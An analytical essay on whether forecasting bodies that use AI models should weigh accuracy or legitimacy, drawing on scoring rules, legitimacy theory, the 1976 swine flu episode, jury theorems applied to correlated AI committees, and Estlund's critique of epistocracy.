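# Should AI-Assisted Forecasting Institutions Put Accuracy or Legitimacy First?

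## What accuracy and legitimacy mean for a forecasting body

A collective forecasting institution is a body with standing rules for gathering many forecasts and combining them into one that other people can use. Examples include prediction markets, forecasting tournaments, and hubs that average several universities' epidemic models. These bodies can now also use AI forecasters, which are systems built on a language model that research a question and return a probability. On ordinary questions about politics and economics, the best AI forecasters do about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the top bots in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. A government can therefore now get a good forecast quickly and cheaply, but whether it may rely on that forecast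 when it makes decisions for other people is a separate question.

Suppose a health ministry must decide in spring whether to buy vaccine against a new strain of influenza. Its forecasting body puts the chance of a large outbreak next winter at 30%. If no outbreak comes, the vaccine will go to waste. An epidemiologist might complain that 30% is far too high, because most alarms of this sort turn out to be false. A taxpayer might accept that 30% is the best estimate anyone has and still object that nobody asked her, that the ministry never explained why 30% was enough to justify buying, and that she can find no office that will hear a complaint. The epidemiologist's complaint is about accuracy. The taxpayer's is about legitimacy, and a better forecast would not resolve it.

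### Accuracy

One winter cannot show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, since 30% allows for an outbreak and for none. Accuracy therefore belongs to a long run of forecasts. It is how close the stated probabilities come to what happens, as measured by a scoring rule over many questions. The best-known rule comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who set it out in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the modern version is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Here is how the ministry's forecasters might fare on three of them:

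| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a large outbreak this winter? | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Will the vaccine arrive by October? | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Will most people over 65 take it? | 60% | No | 0.36 |

The average score is 0.16. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Someone who answered 0%, 100% and 100% would be right two times out of three but would score 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%.

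The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and result, which gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an outbreak is 30% and reports a probability of x. Her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − x)² + 0.7x², which simplifies to (x − 0.3)² + 0.21 and is smallest when x is 0.3, her real belief. If the gap were not squared, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4x, which is smallest at zero, so she would do best to report no risk at all. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a proper scoring rule as one under which the honest report minimises the expected penalty. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that no other report does as well.

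Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a scoring rule to discourage forecasters from "hedging" or "playing the system". Under older schemes, he complained, forecasters could end up doing this because the score was often easier to analyse than the weather. His rule works only on forecasters who care about their score. An official who expects a scandal if she misses an epidemic has another reason to overstate its probability.

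Calibration, a narrower virtue, is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when his colleagues put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Good calibration alone is not very useful, though. In a smaller example from Brier, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale (Brier's original numbers are twice as large). The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather, did better, scoring about 0.10. A pandemic forecaster who repeats the historical average every year has the same defect, because her forecasts give the ministry no warning in the year a pandemic comes.

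### Legitimacy

Legitimacy can be normative or perceived. Normative legitimacy is the right of a body to decide, or to have its output relied on, in a way that those affected have reason to accept. Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard the body as rightful, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate when its subjects had faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality.

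Public trust in a forecasting body does not always match its right to be heeded. A ministry could win wide trust for its forecasting panel by hiding that vaccine makers pay the members. The public could also detest a careful and open panel because its forecasts were unwelcome. So a survey cannot settle whether a body has the right to be heeded, but it does show the beliefs that any public justification will have to address.

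Philosophers disagree about what confers normative legitimacy, but some requirements recur. A tradition going back to Rousseau holds that a decision binds people only if all of them could take part equally in making it. John Rawls held that decisions should rest on public reasons, which all reasonable citizens could endorse, so a ministry must be able to say why it bought the vaccine. Kant denied any right of revolution but insisted that citizens be free to say publicly where a ruler had wronged them. A forecasting body would be contestable in this sense if people could challenge its forecasts and get an answer. The law should also authorise the body and set what it may decide, and someone should be accountable for the result. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymakers, requires a named person to answer for each decision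 to which a language model contributed, and does not allow that responsibility to pass to the model.

Theorists have long disagreed about how much results also matter to legitimacy. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair procedure makes a decision legitimate, however good or bad the decision is. Instrumentalists hold that only the quality of the outcomes matters. Their best-known argument for democracy relies on a jury theorem, which relates the chance that a group is right to its members' competence and independence. Others combine the two views. David Estlund, for example, holds that a legitimate procedure must tend to find right answers, and that the claim that it does so must be acceptable from all qualified points of view.

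Whether accuracy competes with a forecasting body's legitimacy or is part of it depends on what makes the body legitimate. On Joseph Raz's account, accuracy is a large part of legitimacy. Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on your own reasons by following their directives than by working things out alone, and a family unsure about vaccination may well do better with the ministry's forecast than with its own hunch. Cristina Lafont objects to resting democratic legitimacy on the power to find correct answers. She argues that citizens would then have to defer as soon as somebody had identified the correct decision, whereas each citizen in a democracy is owed a justification. Her objection seems much stronger against deferring to decisions than against deferring to probabilities. A taxpayer who accepts that an outbreak has a 30% chance has deferred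 about the state of the world, but she remains free to argue about what to do. She keeps that freedom only to the extent that the forecast can be separated from the decision.

### Where values enter a forecast

The ministry's decision depends on a factual question, how likely the outbreak is, and a value judgment, what risk is worth taking. Say the vaccine costs 100 million and would prevent 500 million of harm if the outbreak came. If the chance of an outbreak is 30%, the expected benefit is 150 million and the ministry should buy the vaccine. The break-even point is a 20% chance. If the ministry values the harm at only 250 million, the break-even point rises to 40% and it should not buy. The chance of an outbreak is still 30%, but the decision changes because the ministry values deaths, missed school and sore arms differently.

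The philosopher Richard Rudner doubted that experts could keep to questions of fact. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and that judgment depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, because their job is to assign probabilities and leave decisions about how to act to others. The same probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might justify injecting pet monkeys but not children, and a scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis who will get the injection.

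Rudner anticipated this. He wrote that to state that the probability is p is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p, which brings the value judgement back in. A forecaster working under a proper scoring rule has a decent answer. Her best report is whatever probability she believes, so she has no level of confidence to choose and the stakes do not affect her report. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore suits a forecasting body better than it suits a laboratory that must declare a drug safe or unsafe. But most official advice is not given as a probability, and *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) revives Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers with an argument that depends partly on the form in which they must communicate their results.

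The ministry's dilemma has a precedent in which the form of the forecast mattered a great deal. Early in 1976 a swine influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and on 10 March the US government's expert advisers on immunisation met to discuss it. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found in *Sencer Decides* that most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but nobody debated the figures aloud. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, then wrote to his superiors of "a strong possibility" and proposed a 134-million-dollar plan to immunise the whole population. He also wrote that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". That value judgement is stated openly and can be disputed, but "strong possibility" is harder to dispute because it mixes how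 likely a pandemic was with how alarmed people should be.

If the advisers had compared numbers, they would have found that the decision depended mostly on the break-even point. At 20%, hardly any of their private estimates would have justified the purchase. One adviser, Reuel Stallones, treated health as an absolute value, which pushes the break-even point towards zero and makes the forecast nearly irrelevant. Another asked what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, and got no answer. President Ford backed the plan, no pandemic came, and the government suspended the programme in December. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of the same study, Neustadt and Fineberg describe officials who were proud of having refused to give the president a number. They recommend numbers because two experts who give different ones have to ask each other why, a reason that has little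 to do with scoring.

A body that publishes honest probabilities and leaves the threshold to ministers still makes value judgments when it chooses and words its questions. The ministry can't learn from the chance of an outbreak how much the vaccine would help. That requires a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given some policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. As for wording, if "large outbreak" means a national total of hospital admissions, the body can record "no outbreak" in a winter when the disease spread widely in one poor district.

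Accuracy also depends on how someone rules on what happened. In June 2026, a $345 million market on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, stalled over whether an interim agreement with Iran met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Traders who had forecast the diplomacy perfectly could still lose their bets because of how that word was interpreted. The scoring rule itself can also favour some users over others. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes scores tied to a single decision threshold, which depend only on whether a forecast falls above or below it. If the ministry scores its forecasters this way at 20%, forecasts of 25% and 95% earn the same mark, which is no use to a hospital that cancels operations at 60%.

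### What job the AI forecaster does

An AI forecaster can enter a forecasting body in four roles, each with a different effect on legitimacy. Serving as a research aid affects it least. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the typical system as an ordinary frontier model inside a program that leads it through a long research process, slower and more expensive than a normal chatbot. An official can read the system's reasoning, reject parts of it and sign her own forecast. The public loses nothing as long as she could defend that forecast without the AI.

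An AI can also be one forecaster among many. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament where they compete alongside people. A body that pools such entries must decide how much weight to give each. Software has no claim to an equal say, so weighting bots purely by their record wrongs nobody, though that is harder to argue for people. Counting every entry equally would be a mistake in any case if one company could submit a hundred near-copies that were wrong on the same questions.

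When an AI forecaster is the only adviser, it replaces the crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced something close to this, a fully automated dashboard on which a group of language models estimates the chance of catastrophes, though readers can still ignore it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in bringing experts and decision makers together to think, and that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Accuracy scores would not measure the loss of these benefits. The swine flu episode supports Harford. If a ministry receives a single number from a machine, its experts don't have to argue about the forecast and explain their reasoning.

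Finally, under a binding rule, the ministry buys vaccine whenever the AI forecaster's estimate goes above 20%. Many people who build or regulate these systems advise against this. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on a forecasting method for language models, describes the method's outputs as decision support that needs human oversight and expert review. Still, Neustadt and Fineberg thought Sencer could have tied mass vaccination to an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, which everyone could have understood in advance and which would have kept a campaigning White House out of the decision. But nobody can check whether the chance of an outbreak is really 21% in the way they can check whether one has happened, and a vaccine maker would have a strong incentive to try to push the forecast above 20%.

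To judge any such arrangement, it helps to ask what it gained in accuracy, what it gained or lost in legitimacy, and who could object. If the ministry adopts the binding rule, the gain in accuracy is the improvement in Brier score from the old panel to the AI forecaster on similar questions. The ministry gains legitimacy because everyone can read the policy beforehand, but loses some because there is no longer an official who could explain a particular purchase. Those with grounds to object would include families in the district that the question's wording left out, and patients whose treatment the vaccine money would otherwise have paid for.

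## The jury theorem applied to a committee of AI models

Suppose the health ministry asks several AI models, instead of one, whether there will be a large outbreak this winter. Each model gets one vote, yes or no, and the minister receives the majority's answer. No company can complain that a rival's model has more votes than its own. A famous theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, also gives a reason to expect the majority's answer to be accurate. Supporters of epistemic democracy, who value democracy at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions, still build on the theorem. If it applied to the ministry's committee, the ministry would not have to trade fairness against accuracy, because equal votes would provide both.

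### Condorcet's theorem

Take a group of n voters, where n is odd so that there are no ties, and a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct answer and that p is greater than one half. He also assumed that the voters are independent, so that learning that one of them was right tells you nothing about whether another was. In modern notation, the majority is right with probability

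Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. Condorcet's theorem is that this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Larger groups do much better, as long as the voters are better than chance:

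| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is slightly more likely to land on the right answer, so the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of votes grows. If each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

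Forecasting is less vulnerable than most of politics to the objection, raised by some critics, that political questions have no correct answer for a majority to find. Anyone can look up in April whether hospital admissions passed a given level by March, but there may be no correct answer to whether the ministry ought to buy the vaccine.

### Why a huge group can still be wrong

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in tension, so Condorcet's assumptions are almost never both true. Voters' errors can be correlated even if the voters never talk to each other. If a laboratory reports a cluster of influenza cases by mistake, every model that reads the report will tend to err in the same direction.

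The usual remedy is to hold the common causes fixed by considering a single question, with the same surveillance data and the same mistaken report. Any remaining differences between the answers come from the voters themselves, so their errors may well be independent. But the voters must then be competent on that particular question, and they won't be if the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. Each juror will probably get that case wrong, and a larger jury would be even more likely to convict. Jurors are plausibly competent across all cases, but they are not independent. Considering one case at a time makes independence plausible, but in some cases the jurors will be incompetent.

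Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem makes weaker assumptions. It requires votes to be independent once the circumstances are fixed, and competence to be high more often than low, so that 0.7 comes up at least as often as 0.3. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below 100%. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each voter is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20% the evidence misleads, and each voter is right 30% of the time. One voter is right on 62% of all questions. A vast group is right on nearly every question where the evidence is good and wrong on nearly every question where it is bad, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* adds that the total evidence may not settle the answer. Forecasters are often in that position. In October, for example, nobody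 knows how a virus will mutate in December.

The conclusion that very large groups are infallible is therefore an artefact of Condorcet's premises. Dietrich and Spiekermann want to drop this conclusion because it has persuaded some people that huge electorates can't be wrong and others that jury theorems are worthless. They think the more modest result, that larger groups are more reliable, strongly supports majority rule by itself.

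### When the voters differ in skill

Even the modest result requires equally competent voters. If each added voter is less competent than the last, a larger group's majority can be less accurate, and in extreme cases a very large group is no more accurate than a coin flip.

Suppose the ministry has one model that is right 90% of the time and four that are right 60% of the time, all independent. With one vote each, the majority is right when the strong model and at least two others are right (probability 0.739), or when the strong model is wrong and at least three others are right (0.048). The majority is therefore right 79% of the time, well below the strong model's 90%.

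The best rule weights votes by competence. A yes from a voter with competence p multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same amount. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each voter should get a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), and the side with the greater total weight should win. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this rule is optimal when the votes are independent and the competences known, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) starts from their result. Using natural logarithms, the strong model gets a weight of 2.20 and each weak model 0.41. The four weak models together have only 1.62, so the strong model always decides the verdict and the committee is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the ministry would get about eleven more wrong verdicts in every hundred.

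Six weak models would all have to agree to overrule the strong one. Adding those six to the committee under the best weights would raise its accuracy from 90% to only 90.1%. A group of weak models alone, with equal votes, can match the strong model's accuracy, but it needs about forty members, and they must be independent.

### How many votes three models are worth

Independence is hard to find among AI models. Error correlation, r, is the degree to which forecasters are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose each of n forecasters has errors with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. If we set the two equal, we get

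m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

the effective number of voters, a formula that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. When r is 0.77, three models are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 voters. As n grows the formula approaches 1/r, so no number of such models is worth more than 1.3.

Even a small correlation between voters' errors can limit a group's accuracy. In the example where evidence misleads on 20% of questions, any two voters' errors have a correlation of only 0.11, yet this is enough to keep even a very large group's accuracy from rising above 80%.

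The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro gave three models of the 2024 generation, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received only the question and some background, and had to reply with only a probability. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with those of each other model. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

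Because the events had happened before the test, the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro therefore flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without these questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. Spiro puts the effective number of independent models at about 1.3 for a committee of three, but that is the upper limit for a committee of any size. The formula gives 1.2 for three.

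Part of this correlation does not come from shared bias. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors on every toss, and nobody could have done better. So 0.77 is good evidence that a fourth similar model would add little, but weaker evidence that a more varied committee would add a lot. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but takes that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions. The Brier scores on these questions are a more telling comparison, with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. Much of the models' error was therefore avoidable, at least for people who could follow the news.

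AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, but greater skill does not seem to make them more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found higher error correlations among more capable models. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek and found a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent voters would have been right 64.9% of the time. The data are one person's record of 24 mostly technology stocks over nine months, and nearly all the recommendations were to buy, so the study probably overstates the problem for ordinary forecasting questions.

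Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence bears on another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. The best single model matched the panel on one set of sentences and clearly beat it on two others. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent voters would have achieved.

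### Whether people copy the models

The ministry could add people to the committee, but they would bring less independent judgement if they all consulted the same models first. Theorists model this with an opinion leader, an outside adviser whom each voter copies with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability of copying. In that model, the correlation would be 0.77 if every voter copied one leader 88% of the time.

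Copying an AI can make each member of a group more accurate but the group's majority vote less accurate. If 101 independent people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time. If each person then copies an AI that is right 80% of the time on a random half of the questions, each person's accuracy rises to 70%. But whenever the AI is wrong, only about 30% of the group is right, so the majority is wrong too, and the group's accuracy falls to 80%. According to a formula that Dietrich and Spiekermann report, a very large group of such people can overcome the AI's mistakes only if each person copies it less than one-sixth of the time.

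Real crowds were never 98% accurate to begin with, but the mechanism is plausible, and Spiro looked for it on Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards the truth, which could explain the whole pattern. After accounting for that, Spiro found that the crowd had closed about 2% of the gap between its forecast and the models' (a coefficient of 0.023), which was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36).

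This is weak evidence that the crowd stayed independent. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. The timing was also poor, because ChatGPT had been public for two months and GPT-4o, one of the models whose influence Spiro was measuring, did not come out until 2024. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

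Spiro then asked whether people and models make the same kinds of mistake. Before ChatGPT, the crowd overrated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with five areas and only 60 later questions, the change could easily be chance. Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from human writing. If so, an official who checks a hunch against a model may get her own mistake back, whereas a colleague might have disagreed.

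### Choosing models whose errors differ

For probabilities, there is an exact expression for what disagreement is worth. Krogh and Vedelsby published it in 1994, and it is now known as the ambiguity decomposition. Let y be the outcome, pᵢ each member's forecast and p̄ the average forecast. Then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

If a committee's forecast is the mean of its members' forecasts, its Brier score on a question is the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose two models put the chance of an outbreak at 20% and 60%, and no outbreak comes. They score 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20. Their mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.16, which is lower than that average by the variance of 0.04. The mean can't score worse than the members do on average, but it can score worse than the best member, as it does here. Taking the mean also isn't always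 the best way to combine forecasts. Teams in the US intelligence tournament improved their accuracy by moving the mean away from 50%.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a London company, tested how much this matters for current AI forecasters. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for bots and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of combining five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

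They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which inflates its score.

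The result still shows why the weights log(p/(1 − p)) can't be carried over unchanged to AI models. They depend only on each voter's skill, which is enough when voters are independent. When errors are correlated, a model's value also depends on which other models are on the committee. An official who bought the three highest-scoring models could pay for nearly the same forecast more than once.

### Letting the models confer

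A committee can also discuss the question before it votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann think this usually helps, because members who share evidence become more competent, even though discussion looks harmful under Condorcet's original assumptions because it makes votes depend on each other.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested committees of AI models on 202 Metaculus questions, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three models forecast separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. The researchers took the median forecast before and after this exchange. They measured accuracy by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

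Groups of three different models with the same information improved from 0.501 to 0.481, about 4% (p = 0.017). When each model held separate facts, the gain was about as large but too variable to rule out chance. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though this could also be chance. Schneider and Schramm ran four comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, so even the gain for mixed groups is tentative. The facts the researchers supplied also failed to improve the models' forecasts before any discussion, so the experiment could hardly show whether models benefit from pooling what they know.

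Copies of one model seem to gain from discussion when they have read different documents. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested three copies of GPT-5.4-mini on 250 Polymarket questions. For each question, all three copies read the same half of a set of documents, and the researchers divided the other half among them. The copies then exchanged arguments and the documents behind them, but not probabilities. Their Brier score was 0.165, against 0.182 for copies that all read everything and also saw each other's probabilities. In the groups with identical evidence, disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round of discussion.

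Some of that gain came from hiding the copies' first estimates from each other. When all three copies read all the evidence but exchanged only arguments, they also scored 0.165. On a second set of 231 questions, though, the copies with divided evidence did clearly better than the copies that had read everything. If the ministry can afford only one model, it may do well to split the evidence among several copies and hide their first estimates from each other.

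### How many votes it should take

A simple majority is the natural threshold when both mistakes are equally bad, but for the ministry, failing to buy vaccine before an outbreak may be far worse than buying vaccine that turns out not to be needed. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied committees that accept a proposal when at least k of n members approve. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including checking facts and reviewing computer code. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested different thresholds on the other half.

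Li and Hai's measure of loss weights each mistake by its cost. Majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing the voting threshold according to the costs, while treating the votes as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Taking the correlations into account as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for the costs of the mistakes. Accounting for the correlations reduced the loss by less, but it changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases.

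They also derived a floor below which majority voting can't push the error, however many models vote. In their model, the floor is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation of the hidden scores that produce the votes. Among the open models from different families, ρ was about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, a committee with an unlimited number of models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Asking the same model three times gained almost nothing.

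Choosing how many votes to require is a value judgement, like choosing the break-even point. A ministry that settles on a simple majority is also making that judgement, perhaps without noticing. A committee that reports a probability leaves the judgement to ministers.

People may also misread published votes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, count a panel as looking divided when at least two members take each side. They calculated that a panel of 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time looks divided on 61% of questions, even though its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A newspaper could report nearly all of those splits as failures of the system.

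Unanimity can mislead people in the other direction. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A committee of near-identical models will seldom embarrass the ministry by disagreeing in public, so it may seem more authoritative than a varied committee whose majority is more often right.

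### What equal votes can rest on

Weighting software by its record wrongs nobody, so equal votes for AI models must be justified by accuracy. The jury theorem does not justify them when the models' competences are known and unequal. The best argument for equal votes is that competences are often unknown. A model that is right 60% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of answering at least 15 of 20 questions correctly, which would make it look at least 75% accurate. Weights based on short records partly reward luck, a problem that US epidemic forecasters also faced when they chose equal weights. This argument weakens as records grow, and an AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a month. But developers replace their models every few months, and one version's record may not carry over to the next.

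There are other arguments against excluding people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any stand-in for competence, such as a university degree, may be misleading, so excluding people by it could make the group less accurate. Good enough records would resolve this concern, since it is about accuracy. The encyclopedia also reports the view that shutting people out of democratic decisions is unfair even when their incompetence is beyond doubt. No measurement could resolve that objection, and no jury theorem supports it. David Estlund goes further and holds that being right more often does not give anyone authority over others.

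The theorem supports diversity, within limits. A forecaster with different sources can be worth adding even if she is somewhat weaker than the rest, because her mistakes will fall on different questions. That justifies giving her a place on the panel, but not an equal vote. If the ministry gives equal votes to citizens whose records differ widely, its reason has to be fairness, and it should expect to lose some accuracy.

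## Should the most accurate forecaster have authority? The dispute over rule by the knowledgeable

Epistocracy means rule by those who know more, or greater political power for them. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word to argue against the idea. A health ministry that already weights AI forecasters by their track records could go much further and let the most accurate one decide when to buy vaccine or close schools. Closing schools is harder to justify, because the state would be compelling families to act on a forecast.

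### The epistocratic argument and a machine with a record

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, traces the case for epistocracy to three premises, which lead to a conclusion that most people dislike:

1. Truth: some political questions have right answers, whatever a vote decides.
2. Knowledge: some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Authority: people who know better should have political authority over people who know less.
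4. Conclusion: the people who know better should rule.

The truth premise is hardly in doubt for forecasting questions, because anyone can eventually check the answers. Estlund accepts the premise for questions of value too, but in a deliberately thin sense. He means only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. So there may well be a right answer to whether the ministry should close the schools, but nobody will ever be able to check it.

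The knowledge premise holds for AI forecasters up to a point. Harford reports scores from ForecastBench, a running comparison in which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best specialised AI systems score 68.8, and the typical superforecaster, a person picked for top accuracy in a forecasting tournament, scores 68.9. Ordinary people average 62.8. These are equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.10 for the machines and the superforecasters and 0.14 for ordinary people. The superforecasters answered questions in 2024 and the machines are answering different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

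If a taxpayer and the AI forecaster disagree about the chance of an outbreak, it is sensible to bet on the AI. But superforecasters do just as well, so if accuracy conferred authority, they would have as good a claim to rule as the AI. Their accuracy also covers only one part of the decision, because forecasting scores don't measure how well anyone weighs lost schooling against lost lives. Even if a forecaster knew everything relevant, its claim to rule would still depend on the premise that knowledge confers authority.

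### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund rejects the authority premise. He calls the inference from knowing best to having a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must rest on something else, and it is tempting to base it on expertise.

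Estlund's argument against it starts from religion. He supposes that one religion is true and its followers therefore know best how everyone should live. If knowledge conferred authority, they would be entitled to rule over people who sincerely doubt them. Estlund thinks the doubters would be right to object, because coercing people requires a justification they could accept, given what they believe. On his view, Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing atheists even if the pope communicated directly with God.

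Not everyone has a veto, because the justification only has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. This leaves out the crazy and the vicious, as well as people who think their race has a right to rule others, but many false views still count as qualified. The philosopher David Enoch objected that the boundary was ad hoc. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) admitted that he had no general account of it, but argued that people can judge particular cases without one, much as they can recognise particular goods without a complete theory of the good. A citizen who rejects an AI forecaster's predictions because she thinks all statistics are a plot probably holds a disqualified view. It is much harder to dismiss a citizen who distrusts the forecaster because its developer sells other services to the ministry.

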